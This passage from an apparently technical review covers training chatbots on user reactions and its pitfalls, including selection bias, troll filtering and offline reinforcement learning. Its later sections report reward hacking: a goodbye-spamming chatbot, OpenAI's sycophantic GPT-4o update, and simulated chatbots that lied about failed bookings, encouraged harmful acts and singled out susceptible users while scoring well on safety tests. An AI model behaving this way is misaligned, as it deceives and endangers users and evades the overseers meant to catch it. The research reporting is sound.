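The 70.7% apparently came from the reward model trained on annotators' choices, so it isn't evidence that users' reactions made version 12 worse. The researchers still cite this failure, along with the four biases, as a reason not to use predicted reactions as a direct reward. They use predictions of whether a user will continue or give a thumbs-up only to help rank training examples. One of several models writes multiple responses to the same message, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training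 example if it scores high enough.

This limits the damage because a biased score only affects the choice among responses that existing models already produce. It might favour the most flattering of several ordinary replies, but it can't push the chatbot towards increasingly extreme ones within the same round of training. The bias could still build up over successive versions.

### Users missing from the log

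Meta's measure of the amount of engagement leaves out anyone who didn't engage during the test, which can make a worse chatbot look better. Suppose 50 people send 20 messages a week and another 50 send four, for an average of 12. If a new version drives away 25 of the lighter users, the average among the remaining users rises to 14.7, even though the total falls from 1,200 messages to 1,100. Meta's other measure includes people who weren't active, so it would show the loss.

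Training logs also become skewed as dissatisfied people leave, because a growing share of the reactions comes from people who like the chatbot as it is. Developers can count everyone they assigned to each version, ask a random sample of former users why they left, and limit how many examples any one person contributes.

Some people keep using a product without ever reacting, which biases the feedback when satisfied and dissatisfied users react at different rates. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies this bias in thumbs ratings, but it applies to any reaction that the two groups show at different rates. Suppose a chatbot gives 800 good answers and 200 bad ones. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users respond, it gets 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so only 44% of the ratings are positive although 80% of the answers were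 good. If the response rates are known, inverse propensity weighting corrects the bias by dividing each count by its response rate, which gives 16 / 0.02 = 800 good answers and 20 / 0.10 = 200 bad ones.

Without knowing how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, we can explain the same ratings in many ways. For example, only 400 answers might have been good, with 4% of satisfied users and about 3.3% of dissatisfied users responding. Collecting more ratings of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

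Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. If recipes make up 90% of conversations but only half of the ratings, they count for 90% of the result. This corrects for differences between topics, but not for dissatisfied users responding more often within a topic, so their best method also uses rough prior knowledge of the response rates. In simulations that treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality, the plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points and the best method by 4 to 13. Similar methods without the prior knowledge were wrong by 22 to 33 points.

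They argue that a company can learn this from its feedback records, by looking at how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. But these figures depend on the quality of the answers as well as on who responds. In the example above, both explanations produce 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Asking a random sample of silent users would be more reliable, if most of them answer.

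Weighting can't correct for people who opt out of data use, because their propensity is zero. They may also differ from other users. Lawyers and doctors, for instance, have good reasons to keep their conversations private, so a log might contain few of the questions they ask at work. Developers shouldn't try to infer these people's reactions from data they declined to share. They can instead recruit people with similar jobs who agree to take part in a study, and avoid claiming that results from the log apply to everyone.

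### Hostile users

Some users deliberately give misleading feedback. A troll might reply warmly whenever a chatbot says something racist, and a reward model would learn to favour such messages. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to separate trolls from helpful users. They trained a program on 200 examples, about ten from each simulated user, to recognise unsafe messages. Half the users labelled their messages correctly, and the other half were trolls.

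To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the examples into several parts. They trained a model on all but one part, used it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this for each part. They then removed labels that disagreed with the predictions, users whose labels disagreed too often, or both. A softer method scored each label partly by how trustworthy the same user's other labels seemed.

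The table shows the final program's error rates. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Subtle trolls wrote only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and always labelled them safe.

| Method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Subtle trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
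| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Score labels partly by user | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove every wrong label, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped with ordinary trolls because they misbehaved repeatedly. Removing entire users was too drastic on its own, since even trolls gave some correct labels. Against subtle trolls, every removal method did worse than keeping all the data. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of the kind of messages these trolls mislabelled, so nothing in it contradicted their labels.

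They also examined real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages. Crowdworkers then labelled 527 messages from 81 conversations. A score that also used a user's other messages identified the poor ones better than a score based on each message alone. They did not test whether removing the poor messages would produce a better chatbot.

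These filters can also remove honest users who disagree with the majority. Even when removing both labels and users worked best, only 54% of the removed examples had wrong labels. A model trained on everyone else's reactions could classify a pharmacist as a troll for repeatedly correcting a chatbot's popular but wrong advice about doses. Developers should have someone check a sample of a user's feedback before discarding it.

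## Training a model on the signal

Once developers trust a signal, they have to decide how strongly to optimize the model for it. A cautious method trains the model only to imitate outputs that users have already received well. A stronger one trains it to find whatever outputs score highest, which gives it more room to improve but also more chances to exploit mistakes in the score. Some recent methods train on the text of the user's follow-up message instead of reducing the user's reaction to a score.

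| Method | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate outputs that got good reactions | Enough good outputs in the log | The model imitates failures that users were polite about |
| Pick the best of several candidates | A reward model that can score new outputs | The winner is often one that the reward model overrates |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward | A limit on how far the policy can move | The policy finds outputs that score well for the wrong reasons |
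| Learn from the text of follow-up messages | Messages that explain what was wrong | The model applies one person's wishes or mistakes to everyone |

### Imitating what worked

The gentlest method, filtered fine-tuning, keeps the outputs that drew good reactions and trains the model to reproduce them. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a game about tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces. A person and a model see the same ten tangrams in different orders, but only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person describes the targets in writing, and the model selects and deselects shapes. They win if the model selects exactly the right set, one of 582 possibilities, within 20 turns. The same shape might look like a bat to one player and a lowercase "w" to another, so the person often has to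 correct the model. Messages such as "good" or "try again" show how the model's last selection went.

The researchers first trained IDEFICS2-8B, an open model that handles images and text, on 25 games between people. After each round of games, an unmodified copy of IDEFICS2-8B used the transcripts to label the player's reaction to each selection as positive or negative, leaning towards negative if the reaction sounded neutral. The researchers then retrained the model on the selections with positive labels and put it back online. Nobody gave ratings during the games, and the researchers did not use a stronger model.

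Over six rounds of about 330 games each, the share of games that players completed with the model rose from 31% to 82%. When Chen and colleagues brought back the starting model in the last round, players completed 33% of games with it, so the improvement didn't come from players learning to give better descriptions. Pairs of human players completed every game.

Chen and colleagues also tried two methods that learn from negative reactions as well as positive ones. One was a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a positive reaction and −0.1 for a negative one. The other was KTO, which trains on separate collections of good and bad examples. Both did worse than imitating only the good selections. The researchers suggest that a negative reaction rules out one selection among very many and gives little idea of which would have been right.

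Filtering worked well here partly because the labels were good. According to human annotators, more than 90% of the selections labelled positive had drawn a positive or neutral reaction. The game also makes reactions unusually easy to read, since the player knows the answer, sees each selection immediately and can't win without pointing out mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained the model only for this game, and think it probably became worse at other tasks.

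A model can only imitate successes it has already had. The model won 31% of its games at the start, which gave it plenty to learn from, but a model that never succeeded would have an empty training set.

### Picking the best of several candidates

A reward model can also choose among new outputs, as in Pang's experiments with 20 candidate replies. This optimizes for the reward more strongly than filtering does, but its effect is limited. If the candidates are random draws, picking the best of n makes any particular output at most n times as likely as before. With 20 candidates, a bizarre reply that the chatbot writes once in a million attempts would appear at most once in 50,000, however high its reward score. The limit no longer holds if developers train the chatbot on the chosen replies and repeat the process, because each round starts from the chatbot that the previous round produced.

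*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model in this way as part of a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). For each request from the WildChat logs, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B generated 64 answers and a general-purpose reward model scored them. Both models were also given a persona, a short summary of the preferences the user had shown in earlier conversations. For example, if a user had repeatedly asked for statistics, answers with statistics should score higher.

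The highest- and lowest-scoring answers then formed a preference pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO). With y⁺ for the better answer, y⁻ for the worse one and u for the persona, DPO maximises

log σ(β × [log (π(y⁺ | x, u) / π₀(y⁺ | x, u)) − log (π(y⁻ | x, u) / π₀(y⁻ | x, u))])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The part in square brackets compares the policy π with the reference model π₀. If the policy has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one, it equals log 4, or about 1.4.

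OpenAI's o3 model compared the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones in later conversations from 100 WildChat users. It judged how well each answer suited the user's persona and which answer the user would prefer overall. A second test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard benchmark of general requests. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won.

| Training | Suits the persona | Preferred overall | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
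|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Best and worst of 64, without personas | 52.7 | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Best and worst of 64, with personas | 61.0 | 51.3 | 77.9 |

Users' behaviour contributed almost nothing to the gain on AlpacaEval. The general-purpose reward model alone produced 56 of the 57 points, which isn't surprising, since AlpacaEval has no user histories. Personas helped more on requests from WildChat, where they raised the score for suiting the user by 8.3 points. But the judge had also summarised each user's preferences, so the test partly measures agreement between two models' summaries.

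Ten people also made 50 comparisons each and preferred the model trained with personas to the original Llama 74.0% of the time. They were judging on behalf of other people, though, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the personas from the effect of the reward model.

### Reinforcement learning on a fixed log

Reinforcement learning removes the limit on how much more likely an output can become. This is especially risky when the model trains on a fixed log, and Jaques and colleagues designed their Way Off-Policy method to control this risk.

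Their chatbots write one word at a time from a vocabulary of 20,000. Q-learning, the standard method they started from, estimates the total future reward for each possible next word. It repeatedly moves each estimate towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the text so far, a is the next word, r is any reward that arrives at this point, and s′ is the text with the new word added. The last term is the highest estimate for any word a′ that could follow, multiplied by a discount γ, which was 0.5. The formula passes credit back to earlier words, which is necessary because the user reacts only after the whole message.

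The problem comes from taking the highest estimate. Suppose all 20,000 possible next words have a true value of 0, but the estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 4. Q-learning uses this as the value of continuing, passes half of it back to the previous word, and adds further errors as it does so.

A chatbot trained on a fixed log can't correct an overestimate by trying the overrated word with users and getting no reward. The errors are also largest for words that rarely or never appear in similar conversations in the log, so the chatbot learns to prefer the outputs it has the least data on.

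The opening section mentioned a chatbot that asked a question every turn. It was trained with plain Q-learning, and part of its reward gave half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark. When a user wrote "hey, what's up?", its reply began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting. how do you work for you". It gave much the same reply when the user thanked it.

Way Off-Policy adds a KL penalty. The policy π maximises

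E[r] / c − KL(π ‖ p)

where p is the language model before reinforcement learning and c, which was 2, sets how much the penalty matters. (Multiplying by c gives the formula from the opening section, with β = c.) At each word, the penalty adds log p(a | s) − log π(a | s) to the reward. The first part discourages words that the original language model considers unlikely, and the second discourages the policy from always choosing the same word.

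If there were only one choice to make, the best policy would multiply each option's original probability by exp(r / c) and rescale the results to sum to 1. With c = 2, one extra point of reward makes an option about 1.65 times as likely relative to the others. A one-in-a-million option would need an advantage of about 28 points to reach even odds, so moderate errors in the reward can't make it common.

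The method also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network, to make the estimates pessimistic. Jaques and colleagues calculated each estimate of future reward five times, with different parts switched off, and used the lowest result. For a familiar word, the five results might be 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1, so the estimate would be 1.9. For an unfamiliar word, they might be −1.0, 0.5, 2.5, 4.0 and 4.0, so the estimate would be −1.0 even though the average is about the same.

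New users then rated each version on the 5-to-35 scale used in the single-cue experiments. The last column shows the strength of the cues that training was meant to elicit from users, such as cheerful replies and laughter, in standard deviations from the average.

| Version | Total rating | Users' cues |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no reinforcement learning | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning | 8.70 | 0.01 |
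| Q-learning with pessimistic estimates | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning restricted to words sampled from the language model | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| KL penalty | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty with a softer maximum | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The "softer maximum" combines the estimates for every possible next word instead of taking only the highest. Restricting Q-learning to likely words didn't help as much as the KL penalty, because the estimates still drifted away from normal language.

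The KL penalty was clearly better than the other ways of doing reinforcement learning, but training raised the cues without raising people's ratings. The best of the trained versions scored almost 4 points below the chatbot it started from, with a margin of error of about 2.5. The second chatbot's score fell similarly, from 18.59 to at most 14.67. The pessimistic estimates made no clear difference on their own, raising the total slightly for the first chatbot and lowering it slightly for the second.

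The algorithm probably wasn't the main problem. Jaques and colleagues also tested it on two simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. In both tasks the reward measures exactly what the researchers want, and the algorithm consistently learned a better policy than the one that had produced the log. They acknowledge that the reward they used for conversation left out much of what people look for.

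These chatbots had fewer than 100 million parameters, so the ratings are weak evidence of how a modern model would respond to the same rewards. Developers now more often train a reward model on the log and use it to score new outputs from the policy, as Han and colleagues did with predicted hearts. This avoids taking the highest of 20,000 noisy estimates at every word, but the reward model's scores are still guesses for outputs unlike those in the log.

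### Rewriting answers after a complaint

The other half of RLHI uses what people write when an answer disappoints them. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the users' messages in WildChat, and in 26.5% of them the user was trying to get a better answer and gave some feedback. Llama then revised each unsatisfactory answer based on what the user had written. The revised and original answers formed a preference pair for DPO, with the user's persona included as before.

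Training on these pairs raised the model's win rate against ChatGPT on WildChat requests from 32.5% to 52.0%. Users' feedback explains only part of the gain, because training on answers that Llama rewrote from scratch, without seeing the old answer or the feedback, raised the win rate to 46.3%. The feedback made almost no difference on AlpacaEval, where the two methods scored 35.2% and 34.7%.

Some of the users' complaints also won't fit the answers in the training data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced all the answers in the logs with Llama's, but the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT left out the y-axis label and Llama included it, training on the pair would teach Llama to fix a mistake it hadn't made.

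The researchers reduced this kind of damage by discarding low-quality pairs, including those in which their reward model scored the revision below the original. Without these filters, more than 80% of the improvement disappeared, so the result depended heavily on a reward model that was not trained on data from these users.

In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues used feedback to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions in which people had already marked the wrong steps, and simulated a user who said where the error was but not how to fix it, as in "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, and helped with science questions as well as mathematics. The simulated user was always right about where the error was, but people who ask a chatbot for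 help with an equation often can't tell which step is wrong.

### Scoring each word in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message without writing a new answer. Their method relies on the fact that a model often answers better once it knows what the user will complain about. They put the user's follow-up message into the original prompt, described as a future message that should guide the answer. The model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its old answer with this extra information. The score for token i of answer y is

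log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎)

where x is the conversation so far, o is the follow-up message and y₍<i₎ is the part of the answer before that token. If the follow-up makes a token less likely, the score is negative and training lowers that token's probability. If it makes the token more likely, training raises it. Because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself, this is a form of self-distillation.

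In one example, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Here are some invented probabilities for parts of that answer:

| Part of the answer | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.1 |
| The comma | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.5 |
| "water" | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.4 |

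"YES" was fine, so its score is close to zero. The mistake was continuing after it, so the comma gets the largest penalty, which makes the model more likely to stop after one word. A single reward for the whole answer would have penalised "YES" too.

The method also handles changes of subject fairly well. When a user who had asked for an email then asked for 27 × 4, the scores were close to zero throughout, because the question didn't imply that the email should have been different. A keyword list, or a rule that counts any reply as approval, would need a separate provision for this case.

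Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for containing feedback. They also trained the larger Qwen model on a random sample of the same size from all of WildChat.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following precise instructions | Hard maths and coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
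| Trained on WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| Trained on random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Trained on WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 |

Most of the gains are small, and the smaller Qwen model got worse at hard problems, but it is encouraging that training on ordinary chat logs did so little harm. The two Olmo models also improved slightly on most tests. Training the smaller Qwen model to imitate the answers in WildFeedback, by comparison, cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because many of the answers came from older and weaker models. The benefit of self-distillation therefore doesn't come from copying the logs. Repeating the training with the follow-up messages shuffled among conversations, as the eBay study did with stars, would show more directly how much the users contributed.

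The method can adapt a model to one person much faster. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. The same language model simulated the user and judged the results, and it judged only style.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also justify the method theoretically. They assume that users tend to send follow-up messages that bring them a high reward, and that the model treats each message as evidence about which answer came before it. The average score is then the user's reward minus another term that also depends on the answer. But the second assumption doesn't fit complaints. "I said YES or NO only" is much more likely after a wordy answer than after a bare "YES", so a model that treated it as evidence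 would infer that the answer was probably wordy and raise the wordy answer's score. The method works because the prompt instructs the model to use the message as guidance, not to infer which answer prompted it.

The method doesn't distinguish reasonable requests from harmful ones. If a user complains about a justified refusal, the words of the refusal may well get negative scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that specify which feedback the model should follow.

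### Learning what reactions mean

All these methods assume that someone already knows which reactions are good. Interaction-grounded learning is the study of whether a program could work this out by itself. The theory gives a precise answer and shows why the approach is difficult with real users.

Xie and colleagues have the program learn two things together: a policy, and a decoder that turns each reaction into a guess about quality between 0 and 1. Maximising the average guess directly would fail, because a decoder that always guesses 1 gives every policy a perfect score. The program therefore maximises the improvement over a policy b that is known to be bad, such as guessing at random. If reactions depend only on quality, this improvement is the product described in the opening section:

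D(π) − D(b) = (V(π) − V(b)) × (d₁ − d₀)

where D is the average guess under a policy, V is the policy's share of good outputs, and d₁ and d₀ are the average guesses after good and bad outputs.

The useless decoder now scores 0, because d₁ and d₀ are equal. But the product is positive whenever both factors have the same sign, and both are negative if the program has a terrible policy and a decoder that labels failure as success.

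The program can tell a correct decoder from a reversed one only if the bad policy is bad enough. With ten digits to choose from, random guessing is right 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a correct decoder then scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while a policy that is always wrong, with a reversed decoder, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the program picks the right one. With only two options, random guessing is right half the time and both scores are 0.5, so it is impossible to tell from the data which is correct.

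The theory fails if reactions also depend on the output. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* illustrates this with a program that has to name a number from 1 to 10. The feedback is the number it named if it was wrong, and the next number up if it was right, going back to 1 after 10. A perfect program produces every feedback number equally often, as random guessing does, so it scores 0 with any decoder. A program that always says "1" is wrong 90% of the time, and each time the feedback is 1. If the decoder treats a feedback of 1 as success, this program appears to succeed 90% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, so it scores 0.8.

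Something similar could easily happen in chat. Users tend to repeat words from the answer, as the user packing for Scotland did with the merino base layer. A program that couldn't interpret the reply might treat "merino" as a sign of approval and learn to mention it in every answer.

The paper's solution is to learn a separate decoder for each possible output, so that the program compares reactions to "1" only with other reactions to "1". This works when the possible outputs are ten numbers, but a chatbot rarely gives the same long answer twice. The method also requires that the reaction not depend on the context, whereas people reply differently to recipes and tax advice. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) keeps the original assumption and looks for a decoder that comes as close as possible to satisfying it, so that once the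 decoded reward is known, the reaction has little remaining connection to the context or output. This method performed better than earlier ones in the paper's tests, but it can't recover information about quality that the reactions don't contain.

### When repeated training makes a model worse

Reactions may contain no such information if the user can't see whether the task succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this problem and the effects of training on reactions for weeks. The study used small Qwen models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, in 127 runs of up to 365 simulated days. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge accepted as successful.

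Most of the runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where customers ask for a particular product. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how well the model's purchases matched 50 test requests. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the average score reached about 50 after a week, then fell to about 25 by day 14. In the year-long runs, models that judged their own work after reading the customer's reaction ended with an average score of 5.

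Kongsilp then had a separate model judge each attempt from only the customer's request and reaction. One version of this judge relied far too much on the reaction. In one run, a customer asked for a pair of loafers, the shopping model bought nothing, and the customer thanked it warmly for trying. The judge gave this its highest score, so the shopping model trained on the failed attempt. Three of the five runs with this judge fell to between 0 and 3 after one night of this training.

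A later version of the judge first asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs with the new judge reached between 53 and 60 by day 14, close to the runs that used the true outcome, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. The new judge was so strict that the model got about two lessons a day instead of 20, though Kongsilp couldn't establish whether this caused the decline. The instructions used to build the new judge also included an example almost identical to the customer with the loafers, so the lower error rate may not carry over to other kinds of politeness.

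Across 97 of the shorter runs, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test because the models were all about equally good then. In the 20 shorter runs with a separate judge, seven models learned from at least one failure that night, and six of them ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13 models, only one ended below 28, and that model never received any lessons.

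The same basic method worked much better with Chen's tangram players, probably because of differences between the studies. Chen and colleagues trained on hundreds of games at a time and kept the original human games in the data, so a few wrong labels mattered little. On the first night, Kongsilp's models sometimes had only one or two training examples. Tangram players also had to correct the model to win, while dissatisfied shoppers could say thank you and leave without correcting it.

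The shopping task is also quite crude. Before training, the models bought something in only 19% of the tests, and they mostly learned to complete a purchase. The products they bought matched the requests no better than before. Both the gains and the collapses might be smaller for a subtler skill.

In a second set of tasks, the model worked in customer service, and the simulated customer couldn't see the database that recorded whether the job was done. Before training, the judge detected satisfaction after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, which is a useful signal. For airline tasks, it detected satisfaction after 6% of successful tasks and 30% of failed ones. The gap between reactions to good and bad outputs was therefore negative, and the theory predicts that training on such a signal will make the model worse. One likely reason for the negative gap is that some airline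 requests should be refused, and customers rarely give thanks for a refusal.

Across the runs, 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. The larger model's completion rate fell from 25% to 2% on airline tasks in 30 days, and from 23% to 4% across all tasks. The judge had mostly judged the customers' reactions correctly, but the customers were sincerely grateful for work that hadn't been done.

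Even when the true outcome was known, the larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%, although its success rate on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often, and it became worse at retail and at telecoms support, which it never practised. There were only three runs of each kind and the tests were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Kongsilp suggests balancing the lessons across kinds of task, but has not tested whether this would prevent the decline.

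## Detecting when the model games the signal

Kongsilp's airline customers gave misleading reactions from the start, because they couldn't see whether their tasks had succeeded. A signal that was informative in the old logs can also become misleading once training changes how the system writes, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that learned to sound delighted by every question.

An A/B test can reveal that the policy is producing outputs the reward model overrates, because users react less well than predicted. But if the outputs draw the predicted reaction without being any better, the test looks like a success. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists common defences against reward hacking, including KL penalties, larger reward models and groups of reward models that score outputs together. A more accurate reward model helps only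 with overrated outputs, because a model that perfectly predicted which users will say thank you would still give high scores to outputs that draw thanks without being better.

### Meta's goodbyes

Han and colleagues checked Love Reactions more thoroughly before training on them than most teams have checked their signals. These hearts are explicit feedback, but the same checks would suit an implicit signal.

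They first compared hearts and thumbs with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta's chatbot, and controlled for how much each person used it on the first day. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of giving hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying (an odds ratio of 1.08). The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These associations are weak. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 31.6%, and a 10-point difference is very large when only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. Friendly people may also give more hearts and return more often regardless of what the chatbot writes.

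Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million messages, 10% of them with hearts, so that it had enough positive examples. On later conversations, it scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Its scores barely depended on length (a correlation of 0.10). To see whether it could predict the effect of releasing a new chatbot, they used it to score ten past models on the same 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with their rates of hearts in live A/B tests.

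That correlation is with hearts rather than satisfaction. A reward model that had learned only that people like cheerful goodbyes could achieve an equally high correlation if the ten chatbots differed mainly in how often they wrote such goodbyes. The comparison also couldn't show what would happen if a chatbot were trained directly to get hearts, because none of the ten had been.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward weighted helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. A KL penalty limited how far each version could move from the original model. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

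| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in predicted hearts | Change in actual hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +18% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +33% | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The actual gains have margins of error of about 9 points, so the predictions were roughly right even after training. But at the highest weight, the chatbot overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot said goodbye each time. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

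These goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain. About 2% more responses contained "bye", and if each was twice as likely to get a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, and the gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users may have wanted a more cheerful chatbot, but more hearts don't prove that it was more useful. The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose, although that score comes from another reward model and its scale is arbitrary.

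Han and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking at the weight of 0.1, but the share of responses with "bye" nearly tripled, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one sample from the milder version, a user said hello and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. Training on hearts made the chatbot more likely to end conversations, whereas Pang's any-reply label favoured provocative messages that kept them going.

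The researchers had prevented one familiar problem by checking that the reward model didn't favour long answers, and the chatbot's answers stayed about the same length, but they hadn't thought to check for goodbyes. If the reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and predicted hearts, a charming answer can earn enough predicted hearts to make up for being less helpful. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only for answers that are already helpful enough, but they haven't tested this.

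*PushGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes phone notifications about videos, reports a similar risk with clicks. Notifications that mention a celebrity or a specific number often attract many more clicks, so a model trained to maximise clicks may invent such details. The system's developers therefore use predicted clicks only to choose among candidate notifications, and have put off reinforcement learning.

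### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI had no such obvious catchphrase to look for when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Although these ratings are explicit feedback, they can favour agreement just as users' warm replies can, because people tend to respond well to it.

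Besides using the votes, the update changed the model's memory and training data, and each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Without a test of each change, it is impossible to know how much the votes contributed.

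The update passed its tests partly because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new version in the A/B test, but OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, so the result partly reflected the signal the model had been trained to improve. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive.

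Return visits probably also counted in the update's favour. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers created many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees told the reporters that people were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI chose. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions return visits, though the second lists "usage patterns" among the measures in A/B tests. There is no evidence that OpenAI used return visits as a training reward, but choosing among versions by how often people return still mildly optimises for return visits.

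Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and run trials with volunteers before release.

Asking users whether they are satisfied may not reveal flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants who discussed their opinions with an ordinary chatbot gave it 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.76 for a version meant to be objective. Participants also trusted the objective version less. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people had more trust in a sycophantic model's competence and morals.

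### Manipulating a few users

ChatGPT's flattery was so widespread that users complained within days. A chatbot that misbehaved with only a few people would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on users' votes could produce such a chatbot. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model using KTO, the method that Chen and colleagues tried on tangrams. Language models simulated all the users and their votes.

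In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. They tended to react badly when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had worked or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence because users wanted encouragement. It also agreed with extreme political views and played down the risks of harmful activities that users were considering.

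The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, while the others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the susceptible users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Most of these descriptions implied that the person was gullible, but the result also held without that clue.

The safeguards they tried gave little protection:

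- **Adding safety training:** Even when standard safety examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The chatbot did score better on safety tests, which made the problem harder to detect.
- **Filtering out harmful conversations:** An LLM judge removed harmful examples before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking.
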